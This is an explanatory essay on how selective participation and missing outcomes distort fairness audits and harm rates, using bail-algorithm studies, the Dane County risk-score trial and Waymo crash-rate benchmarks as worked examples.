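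The published numbers imply that, among defendants with misconduct potential (those who would miss court or be rearrested if released), the algorithm would release about 65% of white defendants and 49% of Black defendants. Among defendants without it, the rates are about 85% and 83%, a difference the researchers could not distinguish from zero. Most of the gap therefore comes from greater leniency towards white defendants with misconduct potential.

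Correcting for selection changed the racial gap by only 1.2 points but raised the estimated misconduct rates by 8 to 10 points. An auditor who ignored the jailed defendants would have reached nearly the same conclusion about fairness but badly underestimated the risk of releasing everyone.

The judges' own decisions also had a gap, with white defendants released 6.8 percentage points more often than Black defendants within the same courts and periods. In the 2022 paper, Arnold and colleagues estimate that 4.2 points of this gap remain when comparing defendants with equal misconduct potential.

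### Why the method needs no monotonicity

Studies that compare judges usually assume that a lenient judge would release everyone a stricter judge would. This is doubtful because one judge may be lenient about drugs and strict about theft, while another is the reverse, so each would release people the other would jail.

The extrapolation avoids this assumption because the order in which a judge would release people stops mattering once the judge releases everyone. A simple model in the 2022 paper shows how. Let each judge rank defendants in their own way and release a share k of them. Let λ measure the judge's skill, as the difference in misconduct risk between the people the judge is least and most willing to release. If risk rises steadily along the judge's ranking, then

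misconduct rate among those released = M − ½ × λ × (1 − k).

Suppose M is 40% and two judges each release 80% of defendants. One has a λ of 0.4 and a misconduct rate of 36%, and the other has a λ of 0.2 and a misconduct rate of 38%. They may disagree about whom to release, but both would reach 40% if they released everyone. If lenient and strict judges are equally skilled on average, the misconduct rates of many judges, plotted against their release rates, will scatter around a straight line that reaches M at full release.

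The method depends on the fitted line or curve having the right shape. Suppose a judge who releases 70% has a λ of 0.4, while one who releases 90% has a λ of 0.2. Their misconduct rates are 34% and 39%, and a straight line through them reaches 41.5% at full release instead of the correct 40%. A quadratic curve allows for skill that changes steadily with leniency, but it requires more judges and gives less precise estimates. The problem is worse for the advice office because its line has to extend over 40 points of participation instead of 10.

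### An algorithm corrected for selection and race

*Building Nondiscriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2025) uses the same approach to build an algorithm. A risk score can discriminate through its inputs. Suppose Black defendants are 10 percentage points more likely to have a previous felony conviction than white defendants with equal misconduct potential, perhaps because of biased policing, and that a conviction adds 20 points to the score. This input then raises Black defendants' scores by an average of 2 points relative to those white defendants. The researchers estimate this kind of gap for every input, subtract it, and fit a new model to the adjusted inputs.

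For this, they need to know the average misconduct potential of all defendants and how misconduct potential relates to race and to each input. They again estimate these quantities by extrapolating across judges. If a court released some defendants at random, it could measure these quantities directly.

An earlier manuscript, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024), gives the results for New York. A conventional model trained on released defendants gave Black defendants risk scores 2.5 percentage points higher than those of white defendants with equal misconduct potential. The corrected model removed this gap and had 12.1% lower mean squared error. The authors call this a rare "free lunch" because both fairness and accuracy improved.

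The two improvements have different causes, though. Correcting for selection alone reduced the squared error by about 12.5% and barely changed the racial gap. Adjusting the inputs removed the gap but lost a little of the gain in accuracy. The adjustment also worked with data from released defendants alone, leaving a gap too small to distinguish from zero. A developer without randomly assigned judges could therefore make a score fairer in this sense, but couldn't count on making it more accurate.

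The 12.1% gain in accuracy is also less certain than it appears. The researchers calculate the squared error from the same extrapolated quantities they use to correct the model, so they never test the gain against the real outcomes of jailed defendants. The conventional model's error was 0.24, roughly the same as if it had given every defendant the average risk of about 39% that the earlier extrapolations imply. Either the conventional model was almost useless for the full population, or the extrapolation makes it look worse than it was.

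Subtracting a racial gap from the inputs requires using each defendant's race, and Arnold and colleagues acknowledge that courts might treat this as unlawful discrimination in itself.

### Doubts about comparing judges

In New York, supervisors assign judges by rota rather than by lottery, and judges can ask for particular days or shifts. Arnold and colleagues argue that defendants usually see a judge soon after their arrest, so neither they nor their lawyers can easily choose one, and that comparisons within the same court and shift remove most of the remaining differences. Defendants' recorded traits were only weakly related to their judge's leniency. A joint test showed no clear sign of sorting, although for Black defendants the result was close to the usual threshold (p = 0.101).

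The exclusion restriction is harder to defend. Judges can release a defendant unconditionally or require money bail, and a defendant who has paid bail has a reason to come back to court. A judge's choice of conditions could therefore affect misconduct among the people released. Arnold and colleagues point out that bail judges make only this one decision and that misconduct is a short-term outcome. They also cite two studies that found no separate effect of the amount of bail, but they accept that the assumption can't be tested directly. About 14% of defendants were released after posting bail, so the problem is limited even if those studies are wrong.

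The researchers partly checked the extrapolation by using recorded traits to predict misconduct for every defendant, jailed or not, and then extrapolating from the predictions for released defendants alone. The results came close to the known average prediction for each race, although the 95% confidence interval narrowly missed the average for white defendants. This is reassuring about selection on recorded traits, but it can't show whether the method handles selection on information that judges see but that isn't recorded.

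Readers who don't trust any fitted curve can use bounds. Counting every jailed defendant as harmless gives the lower bound on misconduct potential, and counting every one as certain to offend gives the upper bound. The bounds are 20.4% and 43.7% for white defendants and 23.1% and 53.6% for Black defendants. Data from judges who release about 90% of defendants put the judges' own racial gap between 4 and 7 points. That range excludes zero without any extrapolation, so it is the strongest evidence in these studies that the gap is real. It still depends on the assignment of judges and on the exclusion restriction. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) also derives only partial answers about an algorithm's fairness and accuracy when judges use information missing from the data.

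These comparisons also measure misconduct from court records. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same behaviour, some defendants rated as having equal misconduct potential would in fact behave differently.

If no judge ever releases people accused of a certain crime, evaluators also can't use differences in leniency to estimate how those people would behave if released. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) proposes filling in the missing outcomes with the experts' shared judgment if there is reason to believe that their agreement reflects expertise. Otherwise, the uncertainty about the overall misconduct rate depends on the size of the group. If the group makes up 5% of defendants, an evaluator who knows everyone else's outcomes can place the overall rate within a range of 5 percentage points.

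Replacing the judges with an algorithm can remove the instrument. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses assignment to different decision-makers to train a better classifier, but an algorithm that applies one fixed threshold to everybody behaves like a single judge. Cases below the threshold never produce an outcome, and similar cases never go to a more lenient decision-maker. A lender can preserve some variation by approving a few applications at random, as Monedo did, but a court can hardly release dangerous defendants to collect data.

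Valdrighi and colleagues propose a fallback for such systems, which is to retrain the model on real outcomes for accepted people and pessimistic estimates for rejected ones. Each estimate is based on a range for that person's chance of repaying. They prove that one round of retraining produces a model within a bounded distance of the one that complete data would produce. The bound shrinks as the lender accepts more people or narrows the ranges. In lending simulations, the method performed almost as well as retraining with every outcome known. The guarantee holds only if the ranges contain the true chances, which the lender can't check from its records alone for people it never accepts.

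## Fairness gaps when groups respond differently

Most of the racial gap in New York's simulated bail recommendations remained after Arnold and colleagues corrected for selection. At the advice office, a gap of similar size can appear even when the AI adviser treats two groups identically. Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups, A and B, can use the office. Both groups have the same mix of problems, and the adviser handles them equally well. The only difference is that the adviser draws in 200 people from group B and none from group A.

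| Per 1,000 eligible people | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Visitors without AI | 400 | 400 |
| Wrong advice without AI | 80 (20%) | 80 (20%) |
| Visitors with AI | 400 | 600 |
| Wrong advice with AI | 60 (15%) | 150 (25%) |
| Correct advice with AI | 340 | 450 |

Both groups have the same error rate without the adviser, but their recorded rates are 10 points apart with it. An auditor would probably conclude from this gap that the adviser discriminates against group B, even though always-participants have an error rate of 15% in both groups and group B gets 110 more pieces of correct advice than group A.

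Real systems attract groups unevenly, as the Johns Hopkins eye exams did with Black and White patients and the promise of AI assessment did with female and male job applicants. The resulting gap can still be useful to staff, who should check more of group B's cases because its visitors get wrong advice more often. But the gap is not evidence that the adviser gives worse advice to someone in group B than to someone in group A with the same problem.

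### When badly served users leave

Changes in who takes part can also close a gap. Suppose a chat service has 800 users in group A and 200 in group B, and each user asks one question a month. Everyone in group A has a 10% chance of getting a wrong answer. So do half the users in group B, but the other half write in a dialect that the system handles badly and have a 50% chance. Anyone who gets a wrong answer leaves, and nobody new joins.

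| Months passed | Users in group A | Error rate, group A | Users in group B | Error rate, group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 800 | 10% | 200 | 30% | 20 points |
| 1 | 720 | 10% | 140 | 24% | 14 points |
| 2 | 648 | 10% | 106 | 19% | 9 points |
| 3 | 583 | 10% | 85 | 16% | 6 points |

After three months, the gap has shrunk by more than two thirds and the overall error rate has fallen from 14% to under 11%, although the system hasn't changed. Group B has lost 57% of its users and group A 27%. If an evaluator reported these losses next to the gap, it would be obvious that the results improved because users left.

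Tatsunori Hashimoto and colleagues showed in 2018 that retraining can make such losses worse. A developer who minimises the average error gives each group a weight proportional to its remaining users. In the example, group B's weight falls from 20% to 13%, so the next version of the model may serve it worse and drive out more of its users. This cycle can start even if the model serves both groups equally well at first. Hashimoto and colleagues propose minimising the highest error rate found in any set of users above a chosen minimum size, which doesn't require the developer to know who belongs to which group.

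How quickly a gap closes depends on how readily users leave. If only one wrong answer in ten made someone leave the chat service, the gap would still be almost 19 points after three months.

### What kind of participation breaks each criterion

Auditors often use more specific criteria than the overall error rate. Demographic parity, or equal selection rates, requires a system to flag the same share of each group. Equalised odds requires the same sensitivity and the same false-positive rate in each group. Calibration within groups requires that, in every group, 10% of the people given a 10% risk have the predicted outcome.

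Suppose the AI adviser estimates a 10% risk of an urgent problem for 60 of every 100 visitors and a 60% risk for the other 40. It flags those 40. Its estimates are correct, and groups A and B start out identical. The table shows what happens to group B's figures when its participation changes and group A's doesn't.

| Change in group B | Share flagged | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Predictive value | Urgent cases among people given a 10% risk |
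|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (same as group A) | 40% | 80% | 23% | 60% | 10% |
| 100 more people with a 10% risk join | 20% | 60% | 10% | 60% | 10% |
| Half of the non-urgent cases stay away | 49% | 80% | 23% | 75% | 18% |
| Half of the urgent cases that the adviser missed leave | 41% | 89% | 23% | 60% | 5% |

Equal selection rates stop being equal whenever a group's mix of risks changes. As in the simulations by Corbin and colleagues, sensitivity and the false-positive rate don't change when participation depends only on whether the problem is urgent, and calibration doesn't change when participation depends only on the stated risk. In the last row, participation depends on both, and sensitivity rises because the adviser's failures are no longer in the record.

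In *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023) show how strongly the mix of risks affects these criteria in real data. They estimated diabetes risk for 18,000 participants in an American health survey, using age, body mass index, and race or ethnicity. Earlier research suggests that screening is worthwhile when the risk is above 1.5%. A doctor who applied that threshold to everyone would screen 93% of Asian patients and 76% of White patients. Among patients with diabetes, the doctor would miss fewer than 0.1% of those who are Asian and 1.7% of those who are White. Both gaps arise because Asian patients tend to have higher risks, even though the doctor treats people with equal risk equally.

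Closing such a gap can harm both groups. To equalise the share of diabetes cases missed, the doctor would have to screen White patients with a risk above 0.9% and Asian patients only above 2.5%. Some White patients would have a test that does them more harm than good, while some Asian patients would go without a test they need. The advice office would face a similar problem after 100 low-risk people joined. To bring group B's sensitivity back from 60% to 80%, it would have to flag half of the group's 160 low-risk visitors, and 72 of the 80 new flags would be false alarms.

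The argument of Chohlas-Wood and colleagues depends on accurate risk estimates for each group. However, an evaluator who saw only the visitors in the third row of the table would think that the adviser understates group B's risks.

### Corrections that leave a gap behind

A developer can remove a fairness gap from the recorded data and still leave a large one among everyone else. Suppose each group contains 100 people who would repay a loan, 10 at each credit score from 1 to 10. A lender used to approve everyone in group A, but only people with a score of 6 or more in group B. To be fair, it now wants to accept 80% of the people who would repay in each group, and it uses its repayment records to set the score thresholds.

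In group A, the lender accepts scores of 3 and above. In group B, its records contain only 50 reliable borrowers, with scores from 6 to 10, so it accepts scores of 7 and above, which covers 40 of the 50. The rule looks fair in the records because it accepts 80% of the reliable borrowers in each group. Among all applicants, it accepts 80 of group A's 100 reliable borrowers but only 40 of group B's 100. Kallus and Zhou studied this problem in 2018 under the name "residual unfairness".

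### How far missing people could move a gap

An evaluator who doesn't know how the missing people differ can calculate bounds for each group and combine them. If group A's error rate is between L_A and U_A, and group B's is between L_B and U_B, then

lowest possible gap = L_B − U_A

highest possible gap = U_B − L_A.

Subtracting the first line from the second gives

width for the gap = (U_A − L_A) + (U_B − L_B).

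The range of possible values for the gap is as wide as the two groups' ranges combined, because the missing people could be the best case in one group and the worst case in the other. Random errors add up to less because they partly cancel. If each group's rate has a standard error of 2 points, the gap's standard error is about 2.8 points, not 4.

The next table applies the formula to groups A and B with the AI adviser. The true gap is zero in every row.

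| People described and assumption | Group A | Group B | Gap (B minus A, in points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone eligible, no assumption | 6% to 66% | 15% to 55% | −51 to +49 |
| Everyone eligible, missing people's error rate is 1 to 2 times visitors' | 15% to 24% | 25% to 35% | +1 to +20 |
| Always-participants, with monotonicity | 15% | 0% to 37.5% | −15 to +22.5 |

The second row wrongly rules out equal treatment. In group A, the people who stay away would get wrong advice 35% of the time, which is 2.3 times the visitors' rate and above the assumed maximum of 2.

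Assuming that missing people differ from visitors by the same factor in both groups narrows the range, but the assumption fails when the groups respond differently. Any shared factor between 1 and 2 gives a gap between 10 and 11 points, which looks precise but is wrong. The true factors are 2.3 in group A and 1.2 in group B, because the adviser drew in group B's difficult cases while group A's stayed at home.

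Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *The Fragility of Fairness*, automated this kind of calculation for the common fairness criteria. Their software needs only each person's group, outcome and prediction. The auditor sets a limit on the share of the population that could be missing, and the software searches for the highest and lowest values of the criterion that fit the data. It can also account for poor proxies for the real outcome, such as performance reviews used to measure how good an employee is, and for a firm's other policies that affect outcomes, such as the interest rate on a loan.

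They tested it on 14 datasets that fairness researchers often use, and judged that about 85% of these suffer from selection. Equal selection rates were the most robust criterion, followed by equal error rates and then equal predictive values. In one test on census income data, they allowed 5% of the population to be missing and 5% of outcomes to be wrong. The possible violation of equalised odds then reached its maximum, so the data no longer ruled out any degree of unfairness.

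Missing people can affect results more when a group is small. Suppose a dataset of 1,000 people includes 100 from group B. The system flags 40 of them, including 8 of the 10 who have the condition, so its sensitivity is 80%. If another 50 people are missing, all from group B, the share flagged could be anywhere from 27% to 60%. If all 50 have the condition, sensitivity could be anywhere from 13% to 97%, because the missing people outnumber the recorded cases five to one.

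These are worst cases, and Fawkes and colleagues recommend adding realistic assumptions to narrow them. Their ranking is also not a good reason for an auditor to prefer equal selection rates. That criterion is easy to measure, but the diabetes example shows that enforcing it can harm patients in every group.

### One firm's applicants or everyone's

Fawkes and colleagues also ask whether a fairness metric for a hiring tool should cover one firm's applicants or everyone who applies for similar jobs. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women are looking for work as engineers. One firm has a reputation for rejecting women, so 400 men but only 20 women apply to it. It hires 10% of each group, which is 40 men and 2 women. Its hiring looks fair among its own applicants, but it hires 4% of all the men looking for work and only 0.2% of the women.

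Using the wider pool is also a problem, because a firm can attract few women for reasons it didn't cause, such as its location. Fawkes and colleagues conclude that no single answer suits every case and that auditors should state and defend their choice. Using the wider pool seems reasonable when there is evidence that the firm's own conduct deterred people. An experiment that varies what applicants are told, like the one by Avery and colleagues, can show whether the hiring tool deters people, but not whether a reputation the firm acquired years ago does.

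### Comparing people with the same potential outcomes

The New York studies compared defendants who would behave in the same way if released. Imai and Jiang (2020), in *Principal Fairness for Human and Algorithmic Decision-Making*, propose comparing people who would behave in the same way under every possible decision. Let D be the decision, A the person's group, and R the pair of outcomes Y(1) and Y(0) that would follow from each decision. A decision-maker satisfies principal fairness if

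Pr(D | R, A) = Pr(D | R).

In other words, people whom a decision would affect in the same way should be equally likely to get it, whatever their group. This sorts people much as the four participation groups at the advice office did, but by their outcomes instead of their participation.

In a bail court, D is 1 if the judge requires cash bail. People are "safe" if they would not commit a new crime either way, "preventable" if cash bail would stop them from committing one, and "risky" if they would commit one either way. The method usually assumes that nobody commits a crime because of cash bail, although raising the money could push someone into theft.

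The two approaches can give different results. Suppose a judge requires cash bail in 75% of preventable cases and 25% of risky ones, regardless of race. Among 100 White defendants who would offend if released without bail, 80 are preventable and 20 are risky, so 65 must pay. Among 100 Black defendants who would also offend if released without bail, 50 are preventable and 50 are risky, so 50 must pay. The judge's decisions satisfy principal fairness, but a study that grouped defendants only by their behaviour after release without bail would find a 15-point gap between White and Black defendants.

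The result also depends on the outcome chosen. A judge can be fair in this sense when the outcome is new crimes but unfair when it is missed court dates.

### The Dane County trial

Imai and Jiang helped apply this idea to a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. Soon after an arrest, a judge there decides whether the person can leave on a signature bond (a written promise to return to court) or must deposit cash. The Public Safety Assessment is an algorithm that scores the risks of missing court, committing a new crime and committing a new violent crime. It uses age and criminal history, but not race or sex, and its scores lead to a recommendation of a signature bond or cash bail.

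From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, clerks calculated the scores for every case but gave them to the judge only if the case number was even. Clerks assigned the numbers in sequence, so this was almost as good as random assignment. In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) analysed 1,891 early cases.

| Judge's decision and what followed | Scores withheld (943 cases) | Scores shown (948 cases) |
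|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, no new crime | 494 (52.4%) | 503 (53.1%) |
| Signature bond, new crime | 211 (22.4%) | 202 (21.3%) |
| Cash bail | 238 (25.2%) | 243 (25.6%) |

Cash bail is unnecessary for someone who would have committed no new crime on a signature bond. When judges didn't see the scores, the share of all cases with unnecessary bail could have been anything from 0% to 25.2%, because nobody knows how the 238 people would have behaved on a signature bond.

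The change in that share is much easier to estimate. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, point out that random assignment gives both halves the same share of people who would be harmless on a signature bond, apart from chance. Every harmless person gets either a signature bond or unnecessary cash bail. If the scores put more harmless people on signature bonds, they must therefore reduce unnecessary bail by the same amount:

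change in unnecessary bail = 52.4% − 53.1% = −0.7 points.

(The version published in 2025 has a sign reversed at this step, but its final formula is correct.)

A simple calculation from the counts gives a 95% confidence interval of −5.2 to +3.8 points. New crimes by people on signature bonds changed by −1.1 points (−4.8 to +2.7). Adding the two gives a change in wrong decisions of −1.7 points (−9.0 to +5.5). The published analysis by Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) adjusts for recorded traits and uses slightly updated data. It also finds no significant effect overall or for men, women, white or non-white people. The judge did, however, agree with the recommendation 5.6 points more often after seeing it (1.7 to 9.5).

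The same subtraction works within each race, so the trial can show whether the scores widened a racial gap in unnecessary bail, but not how wide the gap was to begin with.

This reasoning assumes that the scores affect behaviour only through the choice between a signature bond and cash bail. A judge who sees a high score might also order monitoring, which could prevent a crime. A defence lawyer could also have warned a client about a high score, because the lawyers on both sides saw the scores too (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*).

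For principal fairness, the direction of an effect is easier to learn from the trial than its size. The change in safe people's chance of cash bail is the −0.7 points above divided by the share of people who are safe. That share is unknown but positive, so the change is negative. If 70% of people are safe, the chance falls by about 1 point.

To estimate effect sizes, Imai and colleagues had to assume that recorded traits explain the judge's decisions. This is doubtful, because the judge also read a police account of the arrest and sometimes heard about the person's job and family. They repeated the analysis assuming hidden factors of varying strength and got broadly similar results, though the estimates for women became very uncertain.

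The judge already seemed more likely to require cash bail from men than from women with the same potential outcomes, and the scores appeared to widen this gap. For new violent crime, the increase was statistically significant among preventable and risky cases. The scores had no significant effect on the gap between white and non-white men. The evidence for women is weak because the data included only 400 women and only 109 people of either sex who committed a new violent crime.

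The summary of the full trial by Danser and colleagues reports modest changes in decisions. Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for new crime, 45% received a signature bond when the judge saw the scores, compared with 58% when the judge did not. But across all scores, 28% of people whose judge saw the scores committed a new crime, compared with 27% of the rest, and there was no significant change in missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness. The summary gives no confidence intervals and no result for the gap between men and women.

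Danser and colleagues suggest that the scores separated high and low risks poorly and that bail deterred few people. They estimate that about 5% of those arrested would behave badly on a signature bond but not on cash bail. If so, the 1,891 early cases contained about 95 preventable ones, fewer than 50 in each half of the trial, far too few to compare precisely by race.

### Groups that nobody can observe

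One objection to principal fairness is that nobody can identify a preventable case, because only one of the two outcomes ever happens. A judge therefore can't follow the rule directly, and a defendant can't prove that the judge treated similar people better.

Imai and Jiang acknowledge that the groups can't be observed. But the groups, like the participation groups at the advice office, don't depend on the decision, whereas recorded outcomes do. If bail prevents a crime, the record shows no crime, and an auditor who relied on it would conclude that the bail was unnecessary. The New York studies also rely on something that can't be observed, which is how jailed defendants would have behaved if released.

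Principal fairness, though, requires both outcomes for every person, which takes stronger assumptions. Ben-Michael and colleagues, including Imai and Jiang, avoid those assumptions by using only the outcome under a signature bond, though they accept that the right decision may depend on both outcomes. The single outcome is the safer choice for a court that wants to know whether a new tool makes its decisions less fair, because random assignment then identifies the change without any assumption about why judges decide as they do. Principal fairness is more useful when there is good reason to think a decision helps some people and does nothing for others, as bail apparently did in Dane County.

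## Harm rates when the exposure changes

The advice office counts errors per visitor. Safety figures for cars and chatbots often divide by something else, such as miles driven, weekly users or conversations. This denominator is the exposure, meaning the amount of opportunity for harm:

harm rate = number of harms / exposure.

Deployment changes both the number of harms and the exposure they are measured against. A robotaxi company that opens in a new city drives more miles and has more crashes, so a rising crash count doesn't necessarily mean worse driving. Dividing crashes by miles corrects for the growth, but not for a change in the kind of driving. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) warns that per-mile comparisons still depend on geography, operating conditions and how researchers build the human benchmark.

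Suppose a driverless fleet has 2 injury crashes per million miles on city streets and 0.5 on freeways, and freeways make up 20% of its miles. Its overall rate, or crude rate, is

0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 1.7 per million miles.

If the company stops using freeways, the crude rate rises to 2.0, although the cars drive exactly as they did before.

### Direct standardisation

Direct standardisation removes such shifts by applying each setting's rate to one fixed mix of settings. Let r(s) be the harm rate in setting s, and w(s) that setting's share of the exposure in the chosen mix. Then

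standardised rate = the sum over all settings of w(s) × r(s).

The method resembles weighting people by recorded traits, except that it weights miles or conversations. It also needs some exposure in every setting. Once the fleet stops driving on freeways, the evaluator cannot measure its current freeway harm rate and must either assume the old rate still holds or compare only the rates on city streets.

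Which system looks safer can depend on the mix of roads used to standardise the rates. Suppose a rival fleet has 1.5 crashes per million miles on city streets and 2 on freeways. With 20% of miles on freeways, the rival's standardised rate is 1.6, slightly lower than the first fleet's 1.7. With half the miles on freeways, the rival's rate is 1.75 and the first fleet's is 1.25.

Driving conditions still vary within a setting. "City streets" includes quiet lanes at noon and nightlife districts at two in the morning, and two fleets can drive very different shares of their city miles in each.

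### Waymo's crash comparison

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, with 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. The crash count includes crashes that hurt people outside the Waymo car, whoever was at fault.

| Area | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
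|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |
| All | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

The last row is a direct standardisation that uses Waymo's miles as the fixed mix. Multiplying each area's human benchmark by Waymo's miles there gives about 1,024 expected injury crashes (3.77 per million miles), compared with Waymo's actual total of about 182.

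The 82% therefore describes only the miles that Waymo drove. The same rates would give a reduction of 68% if the company had split its miles evenly between Phoenix and Los Angeles, and 90% if it had driven only in San Francisco. To estimate what would happen if Waymo replaced every driver in these areas, a government would have to weight both sets of rates by human miles instead.

### Matching place, road and time

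The human benchmarks in the table already include a similar adjustment within each area. Chen, Scanlon and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Benchmarks*, divided counties into cells of about 1.27 square kilometres. They calculated the human crash rate in each cell from police records and traffic counts, then weighted the cells by Waymo's miles. In San Francisco, this raised the benchmark for police-reported crashes from 5.86 to 8.08 per million miles, because Waymo drove more in the parts of the city where human crash rates are higher. In the county that contains Phoenix, it rose from 4.31 to 4.91.

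The adjustment can also lower the benchmark, as it did when Waymo had driven most of its first 100,000 San Francisco miles in the Sunset, a neighbourhood with relatively few crashes. The company later expanded into the riskier north-east of the city. Anyone who compared its crude rates before and after the expansion could have mistaken the effect of the new area for worse driving.

Chen and colleagues, all Waymo employees, accept that hidden differences can remain within a cell. For example, most human traffic might use a fast main road while Waymo's cars take the side streets. The cells can't be much smaller because the traffic counts leave out many local roads and police records often give imprecise locations.

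The benchmark covers only surface streets (all roads except freeways). Waymo says its freeway mileage is still limited, so any freeway miles in the 271.3 million would make its rate look only slightly better than it should. With the invented rates above, a fleet that drove 5% of its miles on freeways would seem about 4% safer than an equally good driver who used only city streets.

The published comparison does not adjust for time of day, because the traffic data are annual averages. According to Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026), its fleet drives four times as large a share of its miles overnight as human drivers do. *Do time of day and day of week matter*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, used hourly traffic data to match 127 million Waymo miles with human driving by place, day and time. Human crash rates between midnight and 4 a.m. were two to six times the average. A human population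 with Waymo's mix of places and times would have crashed 1.41 to 1.71 times as often as the overall population, depending on the severity of the crash. Waymo's injury-crash rate was 82% below that matched benchmark. Since matching by time generally raises the human benchmark, the published comparison probably understates how far Waymo's crash rate is below the human rate.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by car insurers, reached a similar conclusion with a different method. Until a rule change in June 2025, companies had to report even trivial bumps, while people often don't report real crashes. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, therefore read 736 reports on automated cars and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Their answer was yes or maybe for 22% of the reports. These included 64 crashes of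 driverless Waymo cars between 2021 and 2024, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 75%.

However, IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports a reduction of only 35% for San Francisco. Waymo's 90% is for injury crashes and later years, so the two figures measure different things, but the benchmarks probably explain part of the difference. Teoh and colleagues based their benchmark on the whole urban area, including Oakland, without weighting it towards the dense districts where Waymo operates. They also had to rely on Waymo for its mileage.

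Their study also found that nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with a speed limit of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Nobody publishes mileage by speed limit, so these shares can't be turned into rates. In *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, Zipper (2026) quotes the engineer Henry Liu, who considers it unfair to compare cars on slow urban streets with human driving in general. Excluding freeways from the benchmark and weighting it by place partly answer this objection, but the benchmark still includes fast main roads.

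### Empty cars, unreported crashes and drunk drivers

A driverless car often has nobody in it to injure. About half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS crashes were empty. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that somebody was hurt in 28% of 167 driverless crashes, compared with 66% of human drivers' crashes. When the driverless car had an occupant, the figure was 44%. Empty cars therefore explain about 42% of the gap in injury rates.

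Jang's figures describe how severe crashes are, not how often they happen, so they don't imply that 42% of Waymo's advantage disappears. As a rough check, raising Waymo's injury rate by the ratio of 44 to 28 gives about 1.04 per million miles, which is still 72% below the benchmark of 3.77. That benchmark assumes that police never hear of 32% of human injury crashes. Without that assumption, it falls to about 2.56, and Waymo's raised rate is about 59% below it.

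Crashes that set off an airbag are a better check, because airbags inflate in empty cars too and Waymo doesn't correct for unreported airbag crashes. The reduction in these crashes is also 82%, which I think is the strongest reply to the objection about empty cars.

Choosing which human drivers to compare a robotaxi with is harder. Human crash rates rise sharply at night, partly because some drivers are drunk. Suppose drunk drivers drive 5% of overnight miles and have 40 crashes per million miles, while sober drivers have 2. The average is 3.9, so a robotaxi with a rate of 2 looks 49% safer than human drivers. But if its passengers would otherwise have taken a taxi with a sober driver, the robotaxi doesn't reduce crashes, because its rate is the same as that driver's.

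Matching by time can't fix this, because both kinds of driver are on the same streets at the same hour. Waymo says no public data exist on crashes and miles for taxis or ride-hailing across this range of outcomes. Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* (2026) argues that companies carrying paying passengers should meet the standard of a careful professional, but says nobody has defined that standard well enough to apply it to a machine.

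Even the crude rate is not very informative for deaths, because Waymo cars have been in so few fatal crashes. Zipper reports two in about 127 million miles, with Waymo not directly responsible for either, while American drivers cover about 80 million miles per death. At the national rate, 127 million miles would produce 1.6 deaths on average, and two or more nearly half the time. Waymo agrees that it hasn't driven far enough to draw conclusions about fatal crashes alone.

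### Crashes without a mileage figure

Waymo's main American rivals don't publish enough mileage data to calculate a crash rate. Jang instead uses quasi-induced exposure, which uses how often a car is hit from behind as a proxy for how much it drives. Among the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit the vehicle in front about once for every eight times another vehicle hit them, compared with a one-to-one ratio for human drivers.

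The method fails if driverless cars brake so abruptly that other vehicles hit them more often per mile. In the IIHS figures, Waymo's cars were hit from behind 40% less often per mile than human drivers, which suggests they don't have this problem, although the difference could be due to chance. For the other companies, Jang's estimate is too uncertain to be much use. The ratio also can't show how often any company's cars crash overall.

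### The freeway pause

On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways because they had repeatedly driven into construction zones. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the department called the freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then paused freeway rides across the United States. It had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026).

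A crude rate over all of Waymo's miles should rise after such a pause, because crashes are less frequent on freeways. *From Stoplights to On-Ramps*, by Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues, estimates that human drivers have 0.7 injury crashes per million freeway miles in Phoenix and 2.4 in Atlanta, little more than a third of the surface-street benchmarks for those areas. The rate also doesn't capture the reason for the ban, since a car that enters a construction zone without hitting anyone adds miles to the denominator and no crash to the numerator.

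The effect on the public depends on what passengers would otherwise have done. Suppose the invented fleet drives 100 million miles a year, including 20 million on freeways, where human drivers have 1 crash per million miles.

| What happens to the freeway trips | Fleet's crashes | Fleet's crude rate | Crashes in human-driven cars | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | 170 | 1.7 | 0 | 170 |
| Passengers cancel them | 160 | 2.0 | 0 | 160 |
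| Passengers use human-driven cars on the freeway | 160 | 2.0 | 20 | 180 |
| The fleet drives the same distance on city streets | 200 | 2.0 | 0 | 200 |

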